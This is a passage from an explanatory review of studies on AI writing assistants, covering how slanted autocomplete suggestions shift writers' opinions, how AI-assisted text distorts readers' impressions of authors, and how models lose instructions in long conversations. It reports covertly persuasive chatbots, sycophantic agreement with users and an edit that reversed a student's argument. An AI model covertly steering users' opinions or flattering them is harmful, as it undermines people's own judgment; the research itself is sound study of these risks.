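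Few writers noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who probably already agreed with the assistant thought the suggestions were unbalanced. Among those who probably disagreed, 30% thought so, and more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

### Five political topics

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Dolan describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026).

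In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some wrote alone. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list.

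For the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions, now generated by GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who received suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the position the suggestions favoured, while people who wrote alone did not.

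Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", which the assistant continued by saying that the death penalty "should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment". The participant had not yet stated a view, and the suggestion supplied one and a reason for it.

About 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its words, but their opinions also shifted. This group may have differed from the rest, since participants chose whether to accept suggestions. However, in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If that was also true here, those who accepted nothing probably started further than average from the AI's position, which would make their shift harder to dismiss as a difference between the groups.

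### Reactive writing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a one-sided assistant. The interviewers replayed each session on screen and paused at the suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking. The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so their figures help explain that experiment but do not replicate it.

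The suggestion appears when the writer stops typing, often while they are still working out what to say next. They read it and start judging whether they agree before finishing their own thought. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing, because the writer first judges someone else's idea and only then draws on their own memories and opinions.

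The participants accepted suggestions they didn't disagree with, even when these weren't what they had meant to say. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted sentences about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then accepted later ones without reading to the end.

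Writers then edited the text they had accepted. They shortened it, changed "however" to "but" and added examples from their lives, but often kept the central idea. One writer wasn't sure that the good outweighed the bad, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society". This left a flat statement that social media is good for society, which does little to express that doubt. Two writers who disagreed with the assistant rejected its suggestions but wrote replies to its points, so it still influenced what they wrote about.

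The same thing could easily happen to the campaigner for the Mill Road library. Suppose they type "If the council really can't find the money," and pause. The assistant offers "it could open the library three days a week instead of six." That is better than closing the library, so the campaigner accepts and adds, "But keep Saturdays, that's when us volunteers do the toddler mornings." The letter now proposes halving the library's hours, which the campaigner had never considered. It still sounds like the campaigner, and the detail about toddler mornings makes the proposal look like the campaigner's own idea.

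The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in control throughout, because they could reject or change any suggestion. One participant noticed that they had left their "original neutral stance" but was "fine with it". Participants could choose which suggestions to keep, but not which ideas the assistant suggested.

In the logs, people with an assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on screen for nearly two minutes of a roughly four-minute session. Bhat and colleagues estimate that writers spent at least 37 seconds of that time evaluating suggestions, based on how long people pause when they write alone.

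The suggestions also affected what people typed themselves. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of mentioning it, and 1.65 times the odds of mentioning it in their own words. Some of this association must come from the writing influencing the suggestions, because the model continues whatever the writer has started. Someone who types "Teenagers get hooked" will see suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids that problem, since people were randomly assigned to an assistant. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone.

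### Persuading oneself by writing

Psychologists found in the 1950s that people can talk themselves into an opinion. In a 1954 experiment, Irving Janis and Bert King asked some students to use an outline to give a talk defending an assigned position while others listened. The speakers generally changed their opinions more than the listeners did. Two years later, King and Janis found that students who improvised such a talk changed more than students who read a script aloud.

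This work suggests that a writer who builds on a suggestion may be more affected than one who only accepts it. Adding the toddler mornings could persuade the campaigner more than pressing the tab key did. The AI experiments described here did not test this prediction, but it fits the finding that suggestions changed opinions more than a list of arguments did.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mental process responsible, but mentioned three possibilities. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something that conflicts with one's opinion, which people may relieve by changing the opinion. In a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people paid $1 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable later rated the task more highly than people paid $20. Those paid $20 had a good reason to lie, so they had less need to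 believe what they had said.

In the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think partly from what they have said or done, and discomfort plays no part. A writer who has just produced five favourable sentences about social media might conclude that they rather like it. The remaining explanation, biased scanning, is that writing about one side of a question brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still the easiest to recall when the writer answers the opinion survey.

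Biased scanning best explains why even people who accepted no suggestions changed their views, because they had still read the arguments in them. Dissonance and self-perception could explain this change only if the suggestions also affected what those people typed themselves, which seems possible given Bhat and colleagues' results on topics.

The explanations point to different remedies. If people's opinions follow from what they have written, keeping the assistant's claims out of the text would help. If their opinions follow from whichever arguments come to mind most easily, deleting those claims afterwards would be too late, and writers would do better to list points on both sides before seeing any suggestions.

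### Persuasion and learning

People often change their minds while writing, and for good reasons. If the assistant truthfully told the campaigner that a neighbouring town had saved its library by cutting its hours, the campaigner might sensibly reconsider. An editor's query can have the same effect, and few people would call that a loss of intent.

The group that read a list of arguments helps separate learning from other kinds of influence. If people had changed their minds only because they learned new points, the list should have worked about as well as the suggestions. Since the suggestions worked better, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concludes that the added information does not fully explain the AI's influence. However, people can skim a list, whereas the suggestions kept appearing just when writers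 were looking for something to say. Closer reading, rather than the act of writing, may therefore explain part of the difference.

People's posts leaned towards the assistant's position by about the same amount from the first sentence to the last. Jakesch and colleagues see this as another reason to doubt that people were simply learning. If good arguments had gradually persuaded them, their posts should have become more one-sided as they went on.

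Even true and relevant information can mislead if it all supports one side. Suppose a writer can think of three benefits of social media and three harms, and accepts any suggestion that seems true. An assistant that mentions only harms might add four more, leaving the writer with seven harms and three benefits. Even if every point is correct and the writer judged each one fairly, the imbalance comes from the assistant's choice of what to mention.

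A reasonable test of a change of mind is whether the author can say what caused it and would still be convinced after seeing the best opposing arguments. Most people in the 2023 experiment would have struggled to explain the change. Only 34% of those whose views matched the assistant's, and about 20% of those whose views didn't, thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

### Whether ordinary assistants do this

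The co-writing experiments show how suggestions can change opinions under conditions that favour an effect. The researchers gave the assistants a strong slant, chose topics on which many people could be persuaded, and measured opinions soon after a single short task. The three studies share several researchers, so a replication by an unconnected team would add a lot to the evidence.

The best evidence of weaker effects in everyday use comes from chat. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters a chatbot to use for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks later, those users had moved by 0.034 standard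 deviations. Another group used a normal chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved them about ten times as far.

| Study | What people did | Shift towards the AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote a post with one-sided suggestions | 0.19 to 0.22 standard deviations |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote an essay with one-sided suggestions | Almost 0.5 points on a five-point scale |
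| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale |
| Velez and colleagues | Used a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points |

Writing one essay with biased suggestions seems to have shifted people's views about as much as talking to an AI that was openly trying to persuade them, though the comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed.

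The covert chatbot had so little effect partly because it raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, views shifted by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because the remarks were brief and unrelated to what the user was doing.

An assistant that helps with an opinion piece doesn't face these obstacles, because the author has already raised the subject and the assistant can make a suggestion at every pause. So the chat results are reassuring about passing remarks, but less so about suggestions in a text that takes a position. Nonpolitical texts can take positions too. A manager writing a performance review has to decide how harsh to be, and a run of mild suggestions could plausibly soften the manager's opinion as well as the review, though these experiments didn't test that.

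In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a favourable or a balanced view of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Those people were chatting rather than writing, but the result shows that an opinion acquired from an AI can outlast the session.

There is less evidence about ordinary assistants. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain ran, participants changed their ratings about 37% of the time, at nearly the same rate with the ordinary baseline version as with the others. But the study had no group without AI, so some people might have given a different answer the second time anyway.

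The baseline may have made people surer of what they already thought. In 28% of its discussions, people ended further from neutral than they had started, compared with 19% for the objective version. Their confidence fell in 3.6% of discussions with the baseline and 13.9% with the objective version. The figures for stronger opinions are only descriptive, but they are consistent with tests in which the baseline agreed with users 72 to 80% of the time. An assistant that usually agrees with an author could therefore strengthen the opinions the author already holds.

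Other studies of ordinary assistants measured the text, not the author's opinion. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues found more neutral essays among heavy users, but this doesn't show that the writers themselves had become neutral.

### Why warnings may not help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried to protect people from the assistant's bias by telling some about it before the task and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

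In chat, warnings seem to make people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their political opinions. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. They changed their opinions about 48% less than people who saw no notice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot was 28% less effective at correcting people's beliefs when brief cues indicated that it favoured the opposing party.

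A chatbot makes its arguments in its own messages, so a wary reader can easily discount them. An autocomplete suggestion finishes a sentence the writer began, and once the writer has added an example, the argument may no longer feel like the assistant's. That would explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the same warning in both settings. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Williams-Ceci has said that a warning might need to appear alongside each suggestion.

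Writers can learn to rely less on suggestions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed people in India and the United States a chart of values attributed to their assistant. Seeing the chart reduced the share of text they took from the AI by an average of 20%. Most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values on the chart, so it probably made people warier in general and did not help them spot particular biases. The study didn't measure opinions, and using less of the assistant's text may not protect writers' opinions, because people in other research who accepted no suggestions still shifted their views.

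### Recording what the author meant

If an author's intent can change during a session, their current opinion is not a reliable guide to what they set out to say. Neither are the sentences they have typed so far, because suggestions may have influenced those from the start. A faithful assistant therefore needs a record of the author's intent made before its first suggestion.

Asking an author afterwards what they originally thought is unreliable. At the end of the 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before they began. The assistant participants had used affected their answers by 14% of a standard deviation. The effect was small, but some participants may have remembered their original opinion as closer to the assistant's than it was.

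The record can be short. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which people rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and listed their reasons before any AI wrote for them. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine." The library campaigner might write:

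- Don't close the library this year.
- Main reason: the council hasn't said what the roof would cost.
- I accept that the roof is bad.
- I haven't decided what should happen if the repair is unaffordable.

The last line is particularly useful because it marks a question on which the campaigner has no settled opinion and could easily adopt one from a suggestion. The author should write the record without help, since an assistant's summary of what the author means could have the same slant as its suggestions.

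When the letter is finished, the assistant can compare it with the record and ask about any difference: "You hadn't decided what should happen if the repair is unaffordable. The letter now proposes opening three days a week, which I suggested. Do you want to propose that?" After adding the toddler mornings, the campaigner may have forgotten that the idea came from the assistant.

The record shouldn't bind the author. If the campaigner has thought about it and now favours shorter hours, the letter should say so, and the campaigner should update the record with the reason. Writing down an opinion can also make people reluctant to change it. For that reason, Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions before the task. A record that leaves some questions open, as the campaigner's does, should reduce this risk.

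The record would not necessarily prevent the shift either. People in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier, and their opinions still shifted. But those earlier answers let the researchers see the shift, and a record would let an author see it too.

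## Why a writer's approval is a weak check

An author who reads, edits and signs an AI-assisted text takes responsibility for it, much as a politician does for a speech. But people regularly approve texts that give readers a different impression of them, and texts that still sound more like the AI than like them.

Suppose the Mill Road library campaigner approves a letter that an assistant has revised. Their approval shows that they endorse the letter, but not that it resembles the ones they write alone. It also doesn't show that a councillor who reads the letter will get an accurate impression of the campaigner, including how firmly they oppose the closure.

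| Test | Question | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Does the author accept the text as a statement of their view? | The author's own answer |
| Resemblance | Does it read like the author's unassisted writing? | A comparison with that writing |
| Accurate impression | Do readers form correct beliefs about the author and their opinion? | Readers' beliefs, compared with the author's own account |

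### What writers approved

Paul Röttger, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest test of approval. Their paper *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports five studies with 2,939 writers and nearly 20,000 readers, all in the UK.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each gave their opinion on three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

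They edited it in only 23% of cases, and most of those edits were minor. Asked which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI's in 63.0% of cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written a paragraph of their own, so they weren't just saving effort.

### What readers saw

Röttger and colleagues then showed the paragraphs to 10,017 other people without mentioning AI. About ten readers rated each paragraph on 29 points covering the writer's political opinion, personality, emotions and background, and the quality of the writing. The main analysis left out cases where the writer had preferred their own paragraph, because that writer would be unlikely to send the AI's.

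AI assistance changed the ratings on all 29 points. These are some of the changes on a 100-point scale:

| How the text or its writer seemed | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

With AI, writers also seemed better educated, richer, and much more likely to be native speakers of English. The odds that a reader would place a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high as without it, which would raise a 50% chance to 84%.

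A reader who finds someone better informed may be right, since the writer may know more than the paragraph they wrote alone showed. So Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' ratings with the writers' answers to the same questions about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the readers' impressions less accurate.

The distortion was smaller when the model had more of the writer's own text. Across the 20 points that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 when the model had only the writer's agreement rating and 10.2 when it had their reasons. It fell to 6.0 when the model had to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one. Writing a draft first therefore reduces the distortion but leaves much of it. The average change was almost the same across models.

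Writers whose own paragraphs readers rated among the least confident gained 18.3 points for confidence with AI, while those rated among the most confident gained 2.6. Some of this gap may be chance, because when ten readers happen to underrate a paragraph, the writer's next one will usually score higher. But confidence ratings also became less spread out overall, so readers had less chance of telling a doubtful writer from a certain one.

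### What writers objected to

The writers welcomed some of these changes. When asked to rate how acceptable they would find each kind from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 80.8 to seeming clearer and 72.5 to seeming more informative. They gave only 35.0 to seeming more politically extreme, and they generally disliked the idea of AI altering their apparent opinions, emotions or background, even though they had just approved paragraphs that did all of this.

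The writers may not have noticed the shift. An author who knows how strongly they feel tends to read that strength into the paragraph, whether or not a stranger would. A shift of 4.5 points is also hard to see in a single text, though it is clear across thousands.

The second study tested whether a warning would help. Some of the 669 new writers had to acknowledge a pop-up message before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions. Some read that AI tends to make people's political opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, some read only about welcome effects, such as greater clarity, and others read about both. Writers who saw no message edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them. None of the messages reliably changed either figure, just as warnings about biased suggestions had failed to protect people's opinions.

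Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk is unlikely to explain why writers prefer the AI's version. That is probably right about the general risk, but the warning didn't tell writers whether the AI's paragraph was more extreme than their own, or which sentence made it so. A writer could believe the warning and still find nothing to correct. Showing writers how strangers had interpreted both paragraphs would better test whether they knowingly accept the distortion.

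### Reducing the distortion in the model's output

The third study tested whether intervention could stop the AI from making writers seem more extreme. The 769 writers gave the model only their reasons, because that kind of input had produced the strongest effect. Without intervention, the AI's paragraphs made them seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did.

The simplest remedy was to add 113 words to the model's instructions, describing the problem, noting that most writers disliked it and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. The shift was then 6.2 points, but the reduction could have been due to chance (p = 0.08).

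A method called reranking worked better. It has the model write several versions and picks the one that should distort the writer's stance least:

1. In advance, the researchers use the main study's ratings to train two reward models, which are programs that predict how people will rate something. One predicts from a paragraph where readers will place its stance between 0 and 100. The other predicts from a list of reasons where readers would place the paragraph that the writer would have written alone.
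2. The writer lists their reasons, and the second reward model uses them to predict a target stance.
3. The AI model writes ten candidate paragraphs, in two sets of five.
4. The first reward model predicts the stance that readers will see in each candidate.
5. The software measures how far each prediction is from the neutral midpoint of 50, and subtracts the target's distance from 50. A positive result means that the candidate is more extreme than the target.
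6. It ignores the sign and multiplies the result by 0.688 if the candidate is more extreme, or by 0.448 if it is more moderate. These are the proportions of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of change.
7. The writer receives the candidate with the lowest score.

Suppose the target is 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint, and three of the candidates look like this:

| Candidate | Predicted stance | Distance from 50 | Difference from target | Score |
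|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| B | 74 | 24 | +4 | 2.8 |
| C | 65 | 15 | −5 | 2.2 |

The software picks C, although B is slightly closer to the target, because more writers mind seeming extreme than seeming moderate. However, the formula considers only distance from the midpoint, so it would give a perfect score of 0 to a candidate at 30, which argues for the opposite side. A model that has the writer's reasons is unlikely to produce such a candidate, but an everyday writing tool should check for it.

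Reranking cut the shift towards extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's version to their own, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%.

Röttger and colleagues think the paragraphs lost appeal because they lost some of the effects that writers like. Readers who find a writer more extreme also tend to find the writer more confident and clearer. When the software picked less extreme paragraphs, the boosts to perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%. If seeming extreme is closely linked to seeming confident and clear, a company that makes its assistant more faithful may also make it less popular.

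The study can't confirm that explanation, because it had no group whose paragraph was chosen at random from the ten candidates. Producing several versions at once may have made the writing worse, whichever one the software picked. The downside was also moderate, since nearly half the writers still preferred the AI's paragraph to their own.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

The last two studies tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. They used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair had one human and one AI-assisted version from the same writer. In half the pairs, AI had changed readers' impressions a lot, and in the other half very little.

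In the fourth study, 802 readers played a game that measures trust. Each had 20p per paragraph and could give any part of it to the author. They believed the author would get three times what they gave and could send some back, so giving more meant trusting the author more. Readers gave authors an average of 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 0.58p where AI had changed little and 2.49p where it had changed a lot.

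In the fifth study, 7,996 readers stated their opinions before and after reading. The AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and close to zero where it had changed them least.

Using AI can therefore win a writer more trust and influence. But these studies counted every change in impression as distortion, including greater clarity, and a clearer paragraph ought to persuade more people. AI also tended to change impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak. The extra trust may have come partly from better writing rather than a false picture of the writer.

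### More extreme or more neutral?

These results seem to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who found more neutral essays among heavy AI users. The most likely explanation is that Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while heavy users in the other experiment could give it only the question of whether money leads to happiness. A model given no position will often cover both sides.

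The studies also measured different things. The essay experiment recorded whether a text took a side, while the UK readers judged how extreme its writer seemed. A model could make writers with firm views sound more extreme and still produce a neutral essay for someone who hadn't told it their view.

However, giving a model the writer's position doesn't guarantee that its text will support that position. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, Claude Haiku received a student's full draft on self-driving cars to edit for grammar, and its edit reversed the student's reason for doubting that America was ready for them. Neither study varied whether the model was given the writer's view, so the explanation is untested. An author should check for changes in both directions.

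### Editing until it sounds right

The writers in the UK studies mostly left the AI's text alone, and they were expressing opinions for a study. People might do better when they care about sounding like themselves. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 81 people, who each chose six tasks from a list that included wedding vows, apologies and eulogies.

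Each participant wrote two of the texts alone. For the other four, they listed some invented details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft from those details, and the participant edited the draft to sound like themselves. The researchers measured style with an embedding model trained to place texts by the same author close together. Given one of a person's unassisted texts, the model picked out that person's other one from 81 candidates 45% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The model clearly detects something personal, but it also misses a lot.

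These are the average similarities for tasks in which people considered their personal style most important:

| Compared with | AI draft | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The person's unassisted writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Other AI-generated text | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two comparisons. The edits brought each text closer to that person's style than to other people's, but the finished texts were still much closer to AI writing than to their authors' own. A score of 1 was never realistic, since even two texts that someone writes alone will differ.

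The participants didn't experience this gap. They rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would like to edit an AI draft again when writing such texts in future.

Their edits may explain why they were satisfied. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". One person, apologising to a friend for shouting in a restaurant, added that it had caused "a bit of a scene", "to put it mildly!" Such changes are easy to notice and feel personal. But people removed only 23% of the dashes and kept nearly all uses of words such as "exploring" and "guiding", which hardly ever appeared in their unassisted writing.

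The measurements also have a weakness, because they treat typing slips as style. One participant added two lines containing "anotjer" and some commas with no space after them. The text's similarity to that person's own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but fell to 0.70 when the apparent typing errors were corrected. The missing spaces were a real habit that appeared throughout the participant's unassisted texts, but few people would say that their spacing made a birthday message sound like them.

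Connor Baumler, who led the study, makes a similar point in the University of Maryland's *When AI Writes for You, Can It Still Sound Like You?* (2026). He says automated measures may miss what people consider important about their own style, and that researchers shouldn't imply that a model knows what someone sounds like better than they do. That is a good reason not to overrule a satisfied author because of a similarity score. But other people may also know the author's voice, and the study didn't test whether a husband or an old friend would have noticed the difference.

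### Signing a text without owning it

People also put their names to texts that they don't feel are theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an experiment in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one card alone, changed up to 30 words of a card written by GPT-3, chose one of three GPT-3 cards, and took one GPT-3 card exactly as it came.

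Participants tended to say the three AI-generated cards should belong to the AI. But for each card, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI when they filled in the author's name on the website. Training the model on a participant's own writing had no detectable effect on their sense of ownership. One participant thought it was acceptable not to mention AI as long as "the person using the AI reviews the text before it is ...".

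In a second study, 96 people chose the author from a menu that included AI, and 71 of them credited the AI. The two studies differed in other ways, but the form probably explains much of the difference in results, because people tend to enter their own name when the space for an author is blank.

The stakes were very low, because nobody had taken the trip and no friend would receive the card. There was also no real opinion for the AI to misrepresent. The result is still a reason not to treat a signature as proof that the signer has adopted the text as their own. The best defence of ghostwriting requires the signer to have done so.

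### How much weight approval deserves

Writers know things about their opinions that no reader or program can. In 52.1% of the cases where the UK writers preferred the AI's paragraph, or about a third of all cases in the main study, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. Many people struggle to put a view into words, and a paragraph they wrote in a few minutes records it imperfectly, so an assistant may sometimes express what they were trying to say.

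This is a serious objection to treating every change to someone's unaided writing as a loss, especially when the person finds writing difficult, like the nurse who asked for help to sound like a native speaker. But the AI paragraphs made readers' impressions less accurate on average, so they can't have stated the writers' views better in every respect. For example, a paragraph may explain someone's reasons better than they could but overstate how sure they are.

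People's explanations of their choices are also less reliable than they sound. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers to a question and explain why. In some trials, the page that asked for their reasons showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to report 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate".

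These people had no personal stake in the answers. In earlier research on moral and political attitudes, which Wu summarises, people noticed more of these swaps at the time, between a third and a half, but they still often defended a position they had just rejected. Nobody tricked the UK writers in this way, and their reasons may well have been correct, but a sincere explanation is only weak evidence of how closely someone has read a text.

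Approval becomes even less informative if it comes late in a project. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced alone. When people had come up with an idea with the chatbot but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both alone. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would then be right about three times in ten. People also overestimated how well they had done.

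Authors often confuse their own work with the assistant's, as the campaigner did with the proposal to open the library three days a week. An author who remembers the assistant's idea as their own has no reason to recheck it before approving the final text.

### When the tests disagree

A text can pass one of the three tests and fail another. The letter that asked councillors not to vote to "save" the library matched its author's writing but gave readers the wrong impression. Compared with people who wrote without AI, heavy users in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

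The author's approval has to come first, because nobody else should decide that a text is good enough to go out under the author's name, as Gordon Lish did with Raymond Carver's stories. But approval is better evidence on some questions than on others. If someone is happy with how their wedding vows sound, a low similarity score is at most a reason to reread them.

The author is a much poorer judge of how strongly a text will come across to strangers. They can't forget what they meant, so they may not notice that a sentence now says more or less than they intended. A neighbour who doesn't know the campaigner's views could read the letter and say how firmly the writer opposes the closure and what they would accept instead. If the answer surprises the campaigner, the letter needs more work, even if they already approved it.

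## How a model's behaviour shifts during a long conversation

An author usually approves a text at the end of a session, sometimes after dozens of exchanges. By then the assistant may have lost its default character, the polite and helpful manner its developer trained into it, or stopped following instructions the author gave early on. Researchers often call both changes persona drift, but they affect an author very differently.

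A change in the assistant's character during a long session doesn't always coincide with a loss of the author's voice. Suppose the library campaigner starts a session with "Keep my contractions, and leave my 'till' alone." Forty exchanges later, the assistant has become chatty and remarks that it loves a good library campaign, but the letter may be untouched. In another session, the assistant stays courteous and businesslike throughout but returns a draft containing "until" and "does not", which removes part of the campaigner's voice.

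Of the ways a model's behaviour shifts during a long conversation, only its growing failure to follow earlier instructions directly threatens the author's voice. An assistant that stops following the author's rules is also likely to return to its default style, which is more formal and less personal.

### How instructions fade

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early measurement. The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One might be told to always reply in French, and the other to respond with lots of joy. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the instruction.

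In 200 conversations with another chatbot, Llama 2 drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. It also gradually began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it could pick up only from that chatbot's replies.

Li and colleagues suspected that a mechanism called attention was behind the shift in behaviour. To produce each new token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much that token contributes, and the weights add up to 1. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000. In a smaller Llama 2 model, however, the system prompt's share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. The researchers' mathematical explanation, for a simplified model, is that the model's own words stay close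 to what came before, while the user's messages bring in new material that dilutes the prompt.

The model followed its instructions less closely as its attention to the system prompt fell, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. As a partial test, the researchers increased this attention by raising the prompt's share to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5, for instance, turns a 4% share into 20%. With this change, the model followed its instructions for longer but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt also helped, and worked better in the later rounds.

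These models are now several generations old, but newer ones also lose instructions. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a test with 50-turn conversations, accuracy declined even when the user set only one constraint, in the first turn. When the user replaced a constraint with a new one, accuracy jumped, then often fell faster than it had at the start of the conversation. Accuracy therefore seems to depend on both the age of an instruction and the length of the conversation.

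What an instruction asks for may matter more than where it appears in the context. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested instructions about how a model should do its work, placing the same ones in different parts of the context. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when the researchers repeated it. But what the instruction asked for explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as where it was. An author might therefore find that an assistant reliably follows an instruction to avoid semicolons but soon goes back to changing "till" to "until".

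An instruction can also disappear entirely. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), a small Llama 3 model kept an assigned style, such as pessimism, until turn 36, when the software deleted the oldest text, including the instruction, to make room. Repeating the instruction preserved the style but filled the small context window by turn 23. Today's much larger windows delay this problem.

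Asking the assistant whether it remembers the rules is a poor test of whether it will follow them. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that models that converse aloud lose an assigned speaking style over several turns, and that retaining information about the style doesn't ensure they use it. An assistant could recite the campaigner's rule about "till" correctly and break it in the next paragraph.

### Falling back on the default

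In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what a model drifts towards when it loses an assigned persona. They gave seven models the personas of fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and held conversations of more than 100 rounds. The user either interviewed the character or asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

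The models' style, their knowledge of the character and their ability to stay in role all declined, more steeply in the practical conversations. Their answers to personality questions also became more like those the same models gave without a persona. A full context window can't explain these changes, because the longest conversation took 110,000 tokens in a model that could hold 262,000.

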